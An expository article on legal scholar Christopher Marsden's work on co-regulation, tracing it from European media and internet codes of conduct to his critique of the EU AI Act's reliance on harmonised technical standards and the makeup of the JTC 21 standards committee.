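# Christopher Marsden on co-regulation and the EU AI Act

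## Marsden's account of co-regulation before the AI Act, 2004 to 2022

In co-regulation, private bodies write or enforce an industry's rules in a formal role that the law gives them or supervises. Christopher Marsden, a professor of artificial intelligence, technology and the law at Monash University in Australia, has studied it since the early 2000s, first in broadcasting and on the internet and later in AI. TPRC's conference biography, *Chris Marsden*, describes his field as "regulation by code", where the code may be legal, software or social. His work is relevant to the European Union's AI Act because the Act leaves much of its technical detail to private standards bodies. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, Marsden had spent most of two decades studying when such bodies deserve to hold public power.

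### Three kinds of regulation

Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with no formal role for the state. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* gives advertising as an example. Australia's national association of advertisers has its own code of ethics, and a board that the industry set up hears complaints from the public. Under co-regulation, the industry writes its own rules within a legal framework. Australian television and radio stations, for example, write their own programme codes under the Broadcasting Services Act, and the communications regulator monitors the codes and deals with unresolved complaints. Under statutory regulation, the law sets the rules and a public authority enforces them, as with the classification of films and computer games in Australia.

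These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. The Law Reform Commission conceded that the advertising scheme might count as "quasi-regulation", because governments might well have stepped in if the industry had not. Kleinsteuber's *The Internet between Regulation and Governance* gives a similar account of press councils, in which the state planned a law and the newspapers responded by offering to fund their own complaints body. Marsden accepted this point from the start. Citing the media-law scholars Monroe Price and Stefaan Verhulst, he wrote that there is little purity in self-regulation "without at least a lurking government threat". If the state is nearly always involved, an account of self-regulation needs to describe its role.

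### The Oxford study and the co-regulatory audit

Oxford University's Programme on Comparative Media Law and Policy spent two and a half years studying codes of conduct for the European Commission, and delivered its final report in May 2004. Marsden summarised it in his chapter *Co- and Self-regulation in European Media and Internet Sectors* (2004). The study covered broadcasting, mobile phones, internet providers, computer games, video and the press in the fifteen countries then in the EU. The researchers started with legislation, moved on to the codes that firms had agreed to, and then tried to find out what the firms actually did. The real differences appeared at that last stage, where some arrangements turned out to be closer to state command than to co-regulation, while others came near to pure self-regulation.

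*Internet Content Self-Regulation* (Marsden, 2004), a set of slides for a conference in Amsterdam, compared eleven national codes for internet service providers. Of these, 91% had a complaints mechanism and 73% had some mechanism for sanctions, but Marsden listed three failings: a lack of resources, a lack of public awareness, and a lack of due process and appeal. Few providers answered the Oxford surveys, which Marsden took as a sign that they devoted hardly any resources to self-regulation. This is plausible, though firms ignore questionnaires for many reasons.

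Marsden was most worried about "notice and take down", the procedure by which a provider removes a page after someone complains about it. Providers, rather than courts, were deciding what was illegal or harmful, and the people whose pages they removed had no effective way to respond. He called this a direct infringement of freedom of expression, and proposed that EU law add a "put back" procedure for restoring legitimate material.

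His general remedy was the "co-regulatory audit". Industry would go on writing and running its codes, but an independent national regulator would inspect each scheme and accredit those that passed. The regulator would examine the market's structure, the firms' motives, the scheme's effects on fundamental rights, and its operating details. For internet providers, it would ask who handles take-down requests, how much legal help each company sets aside for them, who looks after freedom of expression, and whether the people who write the code and judge the complaints are independent enough of the industry.

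Marsden also wanted industry people to be a minority on the boards of these bodies, and members to serve fixed terms. He feared that firms could hold their regulator "to ransom" if they paid for it through a separate funding board, and he preferred a compulsory levy like the one British premium-rate telephone companies already paid. He thought a self-regulator should at least publish the number of its rulings, its findings, and a summary of complaints under each clause of the code.

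He thought all this "a minimal price to pay" for self-regulation that worked in the public interest. But the same chapter warns that co-regulation may lose the speed and flexibility that made it attractive if government is directly involved, particularly if it has powers to punish. An audit is an attempt to have some public control without that loss, but the Oxford study could not settle how much control is enough.

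### A scale from 0 to 11

Marsden returned to the problem in a second study for the Commission, with Jonathan Cave, an economist at the University of Warwick. *Options for and Effectiveness of Internet Self- and Co-Regulation* (Cave, Marsden and Simmons, 2008) drew on 21 case studies carried out between June and September 2007. The team used the same method for each, recording how the body formed, admitted members, made rules, monitored and enforced them, and evaluated itself. In *Quis custodiet ipsos custodies in the Internet*, Cave and Marsden (2008) called all such organisations "XROs", where X stood for "self" or "co".

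The immediate purpose was to improve the Commission's impact assessments, the studies it makes before proposing a law. Cave and Marsden argued that officials should treat existing private bodies as part of the situation a law would change, and consider whether to support them or delegate to them. They also saw drawbacks to delegation. One of their examples was a nominally voluntary British and French plan under which internet providers would police copyright or be fined. The providers would do this work mainly for the benefit of the owners of films and music.

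The EU already had official definitions of self-regulation and co-regulation, from a 2003 agreement between its Parliament, Council and Commission. In co-regulation, an EU law sets objectives and entrusts recognised private parties with meeting them. The agreement did not change the EU's separate system of product standards, on which the AI Act would later build. It ruled out both self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". In practice, despite the rule about rights, several of the bodies in the case studies dealt with speech: hotlines for reporting illegal content, age ratings, and schemes for filtering websites.

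Marsden's account is best known for the scale that came out of this study. The scale ranks schemes by how much government takes part. Marsden compared it to the Beaufort scale of wind force in his 2011 book, and presented it as twelve steps in *Internet co-regulation and constitutionalism* (2012).

| Step | Type | Government's role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Pure" unenforced self-regulation | Informal contact only | Second Life, a virtual world |
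| 1 | Acknowledged self-regulation | Discussion, no formal recognition | Bebo, a social network |
| 2 | Post facto standardised self-regulation | Approves standards later | World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) |
| 3 | Standardised self-regulation | Formally approves standards | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols |
| 4 | Discussed self-regulation | Informal talks on principles beforehand, no approval or audit | IMCB, which classified mobile content in Britain |
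| 5 | Recognised self-regulation | Recognises the body, which has an informal policy role | ISPA, the British providers' association |
| 6 | Co-founded self-regulation | Helps negotiate the body into being, no role in outcomes | Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI) |
| 7 | Sanctioned self-regulation | Recognises the body, which has a formal policy role | PEGI, the European age ratings for games |
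| 8 | Approved self-regulation | Less formal talks beforehand, then recognition or approval | Hotlines for illegal content |
| 9 | Approved compulsory co-regulation | Formal talks beforehand, then approval and audit of process | ICANN, which manages internet domain names |
| 10 | Scrutinised co-regulation | As at 9, plus yearly approval of budget and process | NICAM, the Dutch media classification institute |
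| 11 | Independent body with stakeholder forum | Imposes the body and funds it by tax or compulsory levy | ICSTIS, the British premium-rate telephone regulator |

The last four steps matter most for the argument about legitimacy. At step 8 the government talks to the industry, approves the body and then largely leaves it alone. At step 9 the scheme becomes compulsory and the government examines how the body works as well as whether it should exist, so Marsden's label changes from self-regulation to co-regulation. At step 10 the government also examines the body's finances and must approve it again each year. At step 11 the state establishes the body and funds it through a compulsory levy, and companies and consumers have their say through a forum. Firms cannot withhold the levy, so step 11 best answers the 2004 worry about ransom. It is also furthest from the light, quick arrangement that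 people usually have in mind when they recommend co-regulation.

The scale is rough. Steps 2 and 3 concern approval of a body's standards, while most of the later steps concern approval of the body itself, and it is unclear why informal discussion (step 4) should rank above formal approval of a standard (step 3). A body can also change position or hold two positions at once. PEGI's ratings are at step 7, but Marsden classed its scheme for online games under step 9, compulsory co-regulation. A higher step does not mean that a body performs better, and Cave, Marsden and Simmons said they made no final judgement on the relative performance of their 21 bodies.

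### What makes co-regulation legitimate

In the book *Internet Co-Regulation* (2011), Marsden argued that co-regulation had become the defining feature of the internet in Europe and that it suffered from a growing "constitutional legitimacy gap". He defined co-regulation in the chapter *Internet co-regulation and constitutionalism* (2011) as "a complex interaction of general legislation and a self-regulatory body". The gap arises because co-regulation, so defined, carries out some public policy without the legitimacy that a statute and an accountable administration give to ordinary regulation.

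Marsden called some of the bodies he had studied "Potemkin regulators", after the sham villages that a Russian minister is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They looked like regulators but had few resources and little substance. He thought they were dangerous as well as illegitimate, because governments had handed them a job that they did badly. This persuaded him that the state should generally take a larger part. He saw co-regulation as a way for the state to return to questions of rights and governance that it had left to companies.

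The works from 2004 to 2012 set fairly consistent conditions for co-regulation. A scheme should divide powers so that the firms it regulates do not also write the rules, judge complaints and control the budget. Someone outside the scheme should audit it. All affected groups, including consumers and users, should have a place in it, though Marsden noted that consumer groups often lacked the technical and legal knowledge to use theirs. The scheme must protect fundamental rights, above all privacy and free expression, and people it harms should be able to go to court. Marsden was less exact about measurement, so a reader of the book could be left unsure whether a scheme adequately meets these conditions or narrowly fails them.

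In the 2012 article, Marsden saw in recent European case law a "long overdue emphasis" on human rights when judges review co-regulation. In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), for instance, the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a copyright society force an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic, partly because the filter might not distinguish lawful material from unlawful. He found less support in British case law. In 2007 the House of Lords held that a private care home was not performing a public function when it housed a resident at a council's expense, so the Human Rights Act did not bind it. By that reasoning, a private body that regulates speech might escape human rights law altogether. Judicial review is therefore the most fragile of Marsden's conditions, because it depends on whether a court will consider a body's public function despite its private form.

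### The first application to AI

Marsden first applied this framework to AI in 2019, in a study for the European Parliament with Trisha Meyer, a media scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. *Regulating disinformation with artificial intelligence* (Marsden and Meyer, 2019) examines how platforms' use of software to find and remove disinformation affects free expression and media pluralism. Marsden and Meyer reviewed the literature, interviewed ten experts, and mapped existing policies and technical tools by type of regulation. They used "AI" to mean automated content recognition by programs that learn to spot suspicious accounts or material and help to moderate them.

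They doubted that the software worked well enough. Facebook reported that its tools detected nearly all the spam it removed but only 38% of the hate speech, and nobody outside the company had audited the figures. Those figures are now far out of date, but the argument about incentives has aged better. Platforms want to show how much they have removed, though a fairer measure would include how much they wrongly removed and then put back. Joe McNamee, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, told them that companies like to delete posts for breaking their terms of service because nobody then has to decide whether the post was illegal. This is the same complaint as in 2004, except that software now makes the first decision.

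Marsden and Meyer adapted an existing classification of media self- and co-regulation into six options for remedies, reducing the twelve steps to a list a legislator could choose from.

| Option | Arrangement | A weakness that Marsden and Meyer saw |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Status quo | Each company enforces its own terms of service, and existing laws continue | Users' free expression depends on widely varying company rules |
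| 1. Non-audited self-regulation | Industry code and self-reporting, no penalty for staying out | No formal transparency beyond the companies' own reports |
| 2. Audited self-regulation | An independent auditor checks members against the code | Depends on the auditor's rigour, and often no penalty for breaches |
| 3. Formal self-regulator | A body that EU institutions recognise, with power to expel members and settle disputes | Some firms may not conform fully |
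| 4. Co-regulation | A parliament or regulator approves the industry's code and can replace it | State regulators often take over in the end |
| 5. Statutory regulation | A public regulator licenses content providers and their moderation systems | Risk of direct censorship, and of mandatory standards that harm competition |

Marsden and Meyer insisted that the regulatory options depend on one another. They placed statutory regulation, where it exists, at the top of a pyramid, above co-regulation, self-regulation, technical standards and individual companies' efforts.

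Their advice is less clear than the table suggests. They considered legislation on free expression premature and possibly hazardous, and concentrated on options 1 to 3. But they judged option 1 ineffective and found no satisfactory example of option 2 on the internet without formal regulation behind it. Monique Goyens, the head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that in more than thirty years she had seen a lot of self-regulation and "not seen much that has worked". They also wrote that robust co-regulation was more likely than self-regulation to guarantee human control over the software. Their reasoning, taken without their recommendations, probably favours option 4.

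They wanted independent appeal, and independent audit of how platforms regulate their users, "as soon as feasible", and they advised against any law that would push platforms towards more automated moderation without strong human review. They noted that under co-regulation the regulator would itself be censoring citizens, so the design had to include a right of appeal to an independent adjudicator.

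The audit had also expanded since 2004, when it was mainly an inspection of money, staff and procedures. For automated systems, they suggested testing replicability. An auditor would run the algorithm as it stood at the time over the same data and check that it gave the same result. This would allow some verification while the company kept its algorithm secret. It would show that the company had described its system truthfully, but a biased system can give the same biased result every time, so appeals would still be needed to catch wrong decisions.

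Two remarks in the study anticipate the argument over AI standards. Marsden and Meyer expected that if any ethical code for algorithms became an industry standard for certification, it would lead to calls for legal standards and enforcement, especially where it affected fundamental rights. They also knew of no convincing case in which a government had successfully made technical standards for content moderation mandatory.

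### Codes of conduct as the usual tool

A year later, in *The Regulated End of Internet Law*, Marsden (2020) recalled three views of internet regulation from 1997. The internet's pioneers trusted collective self-regulation. Broadcasters, telephone companies and newspapers wanted the state to regulate. Others thought state regulation was inevitable once everyone was online, but wanted it to be responsive and to respect human rights. The pioneers had seemed to win, but according to Marsden their view faltered in 2018, when governments, and the EU above all, intervened in data protection, consumer protection and competition. He thought co-regulation was now replacing self-regulation.

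In 2022, the EU was about to agree its Digital Services Act, a law on the duties of online platforms, and legislatures elsewhere were debating their own laws. Marsden argued that codes of conduct would accompany this "hard law" over the coming decade and would probably become the preferred way to enforce it. He also expected some direct enforcement, notably against app stores under competition law, but thought that codes would play a large part there too.

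His case study was disinformation, where the EU had relied since 2018 on a code that the companies wrote under the Commission's supervision. In 2019 he and Meyer had warned that merely continuing with that code, without an audit, would be ineffective and could damage European policymaking. In 2022 he expected codes of this kind to be backed by statute, as the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models would be. A statute gives the regulator a fallback when a code fails, but it does not by itself provide the independent audit and appeal that he and Meyer had asked for.

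## The 2021 AI Act proposal and Marsden's claim that it could deregulate AI

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a single law for every EU country. The proposal banned a few practices, required some systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they were AI, and placed no new requirements on most software. Its most detailed rules covered high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Commission based these rules on the method it already used to regulate toys, lifts and medical devices. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), traced much of the wording to a 2008 EU decision on product safety.

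### How a technical standard gains legal force

The Act sets only broad requirements for high-risk systems and doesn't specify which tests engineers should run. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks, train it on suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and make it accurate and secure.

The Commission therefore asks the European standards bodies to fill in the detail. Its request to CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act listed ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, EU officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advisers but do not write the text.

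Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission assesses whether it matches the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, and it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows the standard gains the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. An authority that thinks the provider's system breaks those requirements has to prove it.

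Providers may ignore the standards and show in some other way that they comply, but few are likely to. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, note that a company which does this takes on the burden of proof, and with it a large commercial risk. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius added that legal requirements of this kind are often too vague to apply directly, and concluded that the real rule-making would probably happen in the standards bodies.

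As a fallback, *Article 41* lets the Commission adopt common specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do this only if it has cited no suitable standard and expects to cite none within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption, but a provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the common specifications.

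The last stage is conformity assessment. In the 2021 proposal, the Act itself required a notified body to check only biometric identification systems, and even these could avoid the check once harmonised standards existed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never have any work. Products such as medical devices would still need any outside checks that their own laws already required.

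### A CV-screening system, from requirement to CE mark

A company that sells software to read job applications and rank the candidates must meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses. One requirement is to use representative training data and examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination. Software trained on ten years of decisions by an employer who mostly hired men, for example, may rank women lower.

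The Act does not tell the company which measure of bias to use, or how large a gap between men and women it may tolerate. A standard could specify both, but these choices are partly moral. Gornet and Maxwell give the example of COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was biased against black defendants on one measure of fairness and fair on another. They argue that standards should define the possible measures and let regulators and judges decide what is acceptable.

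If the Commission has cited a standard on data quality and the company follows it, the company has the presumption of conformity for data. It must meet the other requirements either in the same way or by its own methods. The company then needs a conformity assessment. For hiring systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control", meaning the company assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks that it designed the software as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database, attaches the CE mark and can sell the software anywhere in the EU.

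The company can reach this point without anyone outside it having examined the software. The CE mark is the company's own statement that it has complied, although consumers often take such marks for a guarantee of quality. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, can still demand the documents and order the software off the market, but it has a weaker case if the company followed the standard.

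### Why this is co-regulation

Marsden analysed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence Co-regulation*, a conference paper with Marta Cantero Gamito, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu. The paper treated the Act's reliance on standards as co-regulation. Legislators set the aims, and the Commission orders the standards and decides whether they take legal effect. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Under self-regulation, by contrast, the industry would choose what to standardise, and its standards would have only the authority that came from market acceptance.

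Marsden and Cantero Gamito thought this arrangement could bring in expertise and adapt quickly as the technology changed. But they warned of conflicts of interest and weak accountability, and doubted that the people who write technical standards were competent to judge human rights questions. The EU's 2003 rule against co-regulation of fundamental rights did not prevent the arrangement, because it had never covered product standards and the EU replaced it in 2016.

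On Marsden's 12-point scale, harmonised standards fit best at step 9, "approved compulsory co-regulation", though this placement applies his criteria and is not his own. The fit is loose because the standards are voluntary in law and the Commission's observers do not amount to the audit that step 9 involves. Step 3, formal approval of standards, describes part of the procedure more exactly. But Cave and Marsden counted only steps 9 to 11 as co-regulation, because only those schemes have the force of legislation behind them, and the presumption of conformity gives harmonised standards that force. Step 10 would be too high because the EU gives the standards bodies grants but does not approve their budgets each year.

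### Could a new law deregulate?

The European Parliament voted on its version of the Act on 14 June 2023, and Marsden used the occasion to make his best-known claim about it. He wrote in *The sky won't fall in with AI legislation*, an article in the Australian newspaper The Courier, that the Act "will deregulate the AI industry". He was more cautious in a Monash University press statement, *How the European Parliament vote on artificial intelligence will affect Australian AI*, where he said that it "could actually deregulate the AI industry, compared to national laws in Europe".

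A law that gives companies new duties can still deregulate if it prevents national governments from imposing heavier ones. Marsden thought Belgium, Germany and France were the most likely to want stricter rules, because they often took privacy and discrimination more seriously than the Commission did. He did not name any national law that the Act would displace.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had made the legal argument in detail two years earlier. They thank Marsden, among others, for comments or discussion, so the two claims are not wholly independent. The Commission based the Act on the EU's power to harmonise national laws to support the single market. When an EU law fully harmonises a subject, member states may not apply stricter rules to it and must admit products that comply with the EU law. The draft Act covered nearly all AI systems, defined broadly enough to include much ordinary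 software, but imposed most of its duties only on high-risk systems. National governments might therefore lose the power to regulate the other systems, even though the EU would leave them largely unregulated.

The argument is strongest for the sale of AI systems, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius believed the draft harmonised completely. For example, a country that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market would have to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaty and get the Commission's approval.

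It was less clear whether countries could still regulate the use of AI systems. The draft preserved other legal duties on users of high-risk systems but had no equivalent clause for users of other systems. It was uncertain whether France's existing rules on the transparency of algorithms in public administration could remain fully in force. Even if countries kept the power to restrict how people use AI, companies could challenge a restriction in court as a barrier to trade. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the Act "may contribute to deregulation more than it raises the regulatory bar".

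The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. If the CV-screening software rejects a job applicant, the applicant can ask the employer for the data it holds on them, complain to a data protection authority, and invoke the GDPR's limits on important decisions made by software alone. Laws against discrimination in hiring also still apply.

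The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), made several concessions to national governments. They can pass stricter laws on the use of remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, and keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Germany could presumably give employees' representatives more say over CV-screening software, though it is less clear whether the clause covers applicants who do not yet work for the employer. Germany probably could not ban the sale of software that meets the Act's requirements.

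Marsden was therefore largely right about the sale of AI systems, but less so about their use. "Deregulate" is a strong word for this, since few European countries had general AI laws in 2023. Countries mostly lost the freedom to pass such laws later.

### Late, weak and Irish

Marsden also doubted that anyone would enforce the Act soon or well. He expected most of it to go unenforced for three years, so that it would have little effect on companies before 2027. The original timetable was a little faster. According to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), the Act would enter into force on 1 August 2024, its bans would apply from February 2025 and most other rules from August 2026. But some high-risk products had until 2027 from the start, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so his date now looks, if anything, too early.

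His evidence for weak enforcement came from Ireland. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish data protection commissioner their lead regulator under the GDPR. Marsden argued that they chose Ireland because it was "business-friendly", and wrote that the commissioner had only just begun threatening large fines, five years after the GDPR came into force. This was an exaggeration, because the commissioner had fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 and its parent company Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, a few weeks before the article.

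The parallel with the AI Act is also imperfect, because authorities in any country where a high-risk system is on sale can act against it, and the country where the company has its headquarters does not have the same leading role. The more serious worry is that these authorities may have too few staff. The Commission estimated in 2021 that enforcement would need between one and 25 extra full-time employees per member state, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called dangerously optimistic. They also pointed out that the draft, unlike the GDPR, gave people harmed by an AI system no right to complain to the authorities. Data protection complaints had led to important court cases when regulators were reluctant to act.

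Marsden considered the GDPR the stronger tool for the next several years. He again cited Ireland, saying that its commissioner had "overnight" stopped Google from deploying AI-assisted search. In fact, Google only postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard while the commissioner sought information about privacy, and launched it a month later. The episode shows that a data protection authority could delay an AI product before the AI Act existed. It also fits poorly with his complaint that the same authority was too friendly to business.

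### Trains, scooters and a medical chatbot

Marsden wanted AI regulation to be more like railway regulation. His *AI Co-regulation*, a set of slides for a 2023 talk at the University of Iceland, describes Britain's Railway Regulation Act of 1844 as the dawn of modern regulation and the AI Act as more like its sunset. It compares Melbourne's trams, which are rigorously regulated, much like trains and airlines, and very safe, with the electric scooters on the same roads, which are only as safe as their unlicensed riders. The talk's subtitle refers to "the presumptive deregulation of the AI Act", and his remedy was transparency and co-regulatory codes of conduct, "with teeth".

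The comparison works better after an accident than before a product goes on sale. In his slides, Marsden stresses how thoroughly investigators examine air crashes. The AI Act makes providers report serious incidents but has no independent body to investigate them. But a high-risk AI system must meet a long list of requirements before anyone can sell it, so it has little in common with an unlicensed scooter rider. Strict regimes can also fail. In *European AI regulation may lead the world* (Open Forum, 2023), an article with George Christou, a political scientist at the University of Warwick, Marsden cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an "egregious example of regulatory failure" after two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

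Marsden also cited Babylon Health, a British company whose chatbot assessed patients' symptoms, as an example of regulators failing to act on warnings. The main facts support him. From 2017 a hospital doctor repeatedly reported that the chatbot could miss signs of serious illness such as heart attacks. In late 2020 Britain's medicines regulator told the doctor that it shared his concerns, but the chatbot had stayed in use throughout. Babylon could certify it as a low-risk medical device without an outside check, much as providers of CV-screening software can under the AI Act. The company's collapse in 2023 is weaker evidence, because it ran out of money and no regulator shut it down.

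### What the final Act added

The 2024 Act addresses some of these criticisms. Anyone who believes a company has broken it may now complain to a market surveillance authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions. A person significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can ask the organisation that made the decision for an explanation. Employers must tell workers before they use a high-risk system on them, and must assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The 2021 proposal had mostly required users to follow the provider's instructions.

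The final Act raised the maximum fine for banned practices and lowered it for some other breaches. The proposal set a maximum of €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for using a banned practice or breaking the rules on data quality. The final Act allows up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices, but only €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, including those of the data rules. The maximum fine therefore halved for a large company that trained its CV-screening software on biased data without the required checks.

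Marsden was too pessimistic about the European AI Office. He expected it to advise national governments, and thought a more powerful central agency was a decade away. The Office is part of the Commission, which has sole power under the final Act to supervise general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, and to fine their providers up to 3% of turnover. National authorities remain responsible for most high-risk systems, so the Office would do little about the CV-screening software.

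In 2023 Marsden expected a separate AI liability law to deal with consumer rights more fully by 2025, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal for that law.

### The Strasbourg alternative and Australia's low bar

Marsden and Christou thought that other democracies would find a better model in the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU that was then negotiating its own convention on AI. They doubted that the AI Act would have much of a "Brussels effect", in which other countries copy EU law, because the Act depends on many other EU laws that a country would also have to reproduce. Countries outside Europe can join a Council of Europe convention directly, as Canada, Japan and the United States had done with its 2001 cybercrime treaty.

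They expected the AI convention to resemble the Act but pay more attention to human rights and, where appropriate, use more co-regulation with industry and independent experts. Its drafters could also take account of language models such as ChatGPT, which appeared after the Commission made its proposal.

The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It puts human rights first, but it is a weaker check than the Act on the companies that worried Marsden. It contains no fines, and it lets each government decide whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to deal with those companies by other means.

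Marsden advised Australia to watch calmly. He wrote that the Act "was never intended to have teeth" and would set "a very low bar" for Australia to match or exceed. The Australian government later decided against a standalone AI Act, and the Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* criticised it for relying on legacy legislation. In July 2026 the government changed course somewhat. It now plans a set of Australian Standards for AI and aims to take legislation to Parliament early in 2027, according to The Nightly's *Rules needed for effective and fair use of AI revolution*.

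## The 2024 article on who writes AI standards and who checks them

Marta Cantero Gamito and Marsden turned their conference paper on the AI Act into an article of the same name, which the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology* published in July 2024. The Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the "residual" risk, what remains after all precautions, is acceptable, but it does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Cantero Gamito and Marsden expected harmonised standards to determine both this and what counts as a risk. They regarded these as value judgements that technical committees had neither the expertise nor the mandate to make, and thought civil society had too small a voice in those committees.

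In the conference version, Marsden and Cantero Gamito had traced the Act to European consumer law and called it a kind of product liability regime. This origin helps explain the difficulty. A faulty toaster usually hurts the household that bought it. Employers buy hiring software, but its mistakes mainly harm job applicants, who cannot switch to a better product.

### How large an error gap is acceptable?

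Suppose 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men apply for jobs through a CV-screening system. The system wrongly rejects 150 of the women and 100 of the men, so its error rates are 15% and 10%. An engineer can measure this gap of five percentage points, check that it is not due to chance, and estimate the cost of narrowing it. If a harmonised standard allowed a five-point gap, the company could sell the system unchanged and enjoy the presumption of conformity. If the standard allowed only two points, the company would have to change the system first. Statistics cannot show which limit is right, because that depends on how much unfairness to women is tolerable for the sake of cheaper or faster hiring.

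The committee would face other choices too, because the company could meet the limit by wrongly rejecting 50 more men, which would help nobody. It could also treat women acceptably as a whole while rejecting far too many women over 50. Discrimination law sets no numerical limit, since courts decide on the facts whether an employer can justify a particular practice. Gornet and Maxwell, who wanted regulators and judges to decide what is acceptable, therefore concluded that a technical standard cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights.

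A committee can avoid choosing a number by standardising the procedure. The company would then have to look for bias, record what it found and take certain steps, but would not have to reach any particular result. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said a company could "tick all the boxes" and the harm might still be there. His comment appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In the same report, Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, conceded that a focus on process tends to make an outcome harder to enforce. A procedural standard therefore leaves the value judgement to the provider, which is little better than leaving it to the committee.

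### Do the committees have the expertise?

Galvagna (2023) reached much the same view a year before Cantero Gamito and Marsden. In *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, she found that standards organisations seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. She interviewed only a few experts, however, so her findings are suggestive at best.

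A dispute inside JTC 21 over the meaning of "risk" is better evidence. In 2023 the two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Some participants, mainly from large American technology companies, wanted to use it for the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. But ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition internationally until JTC 21 considered it in the light of a law.

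This supports Cantero Gamito and Marsden, because technical experts had worked for years with a definition unsuitable for protecting rights. But members of JTC 21 noticed the problem, and the European Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable for this part of the Act.

The same problem could recur in international standard-setting. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones. It found named editors for seven of these international standards, and six of those editors represented companies. Civil society groups with a place in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the international committee, and joining would roughly double their work.

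### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mostly from LinkedIn. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. It may also be skewed, because consultants have a stronger motive than civil servants to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in what people reported about themselves.

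In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry still made up the majority, and said this was natural for highly technical standards. A year later it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may be compatible, since membership changes and some of the independents might in fact be consultants. The results are on a CEN-CENELEC platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

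Who votes on a standard matters more than how many people help draft it. Experts write the drafts in working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. National standards bodies take the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts after consulting their own committees. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society had 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one. Four European organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, have a legal right to take part in standard-setting and receive EU money to do so, but they cannot vote.

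A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from people representing seven countries, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also saw employees of one company support each other from different delegations. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, though a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee.

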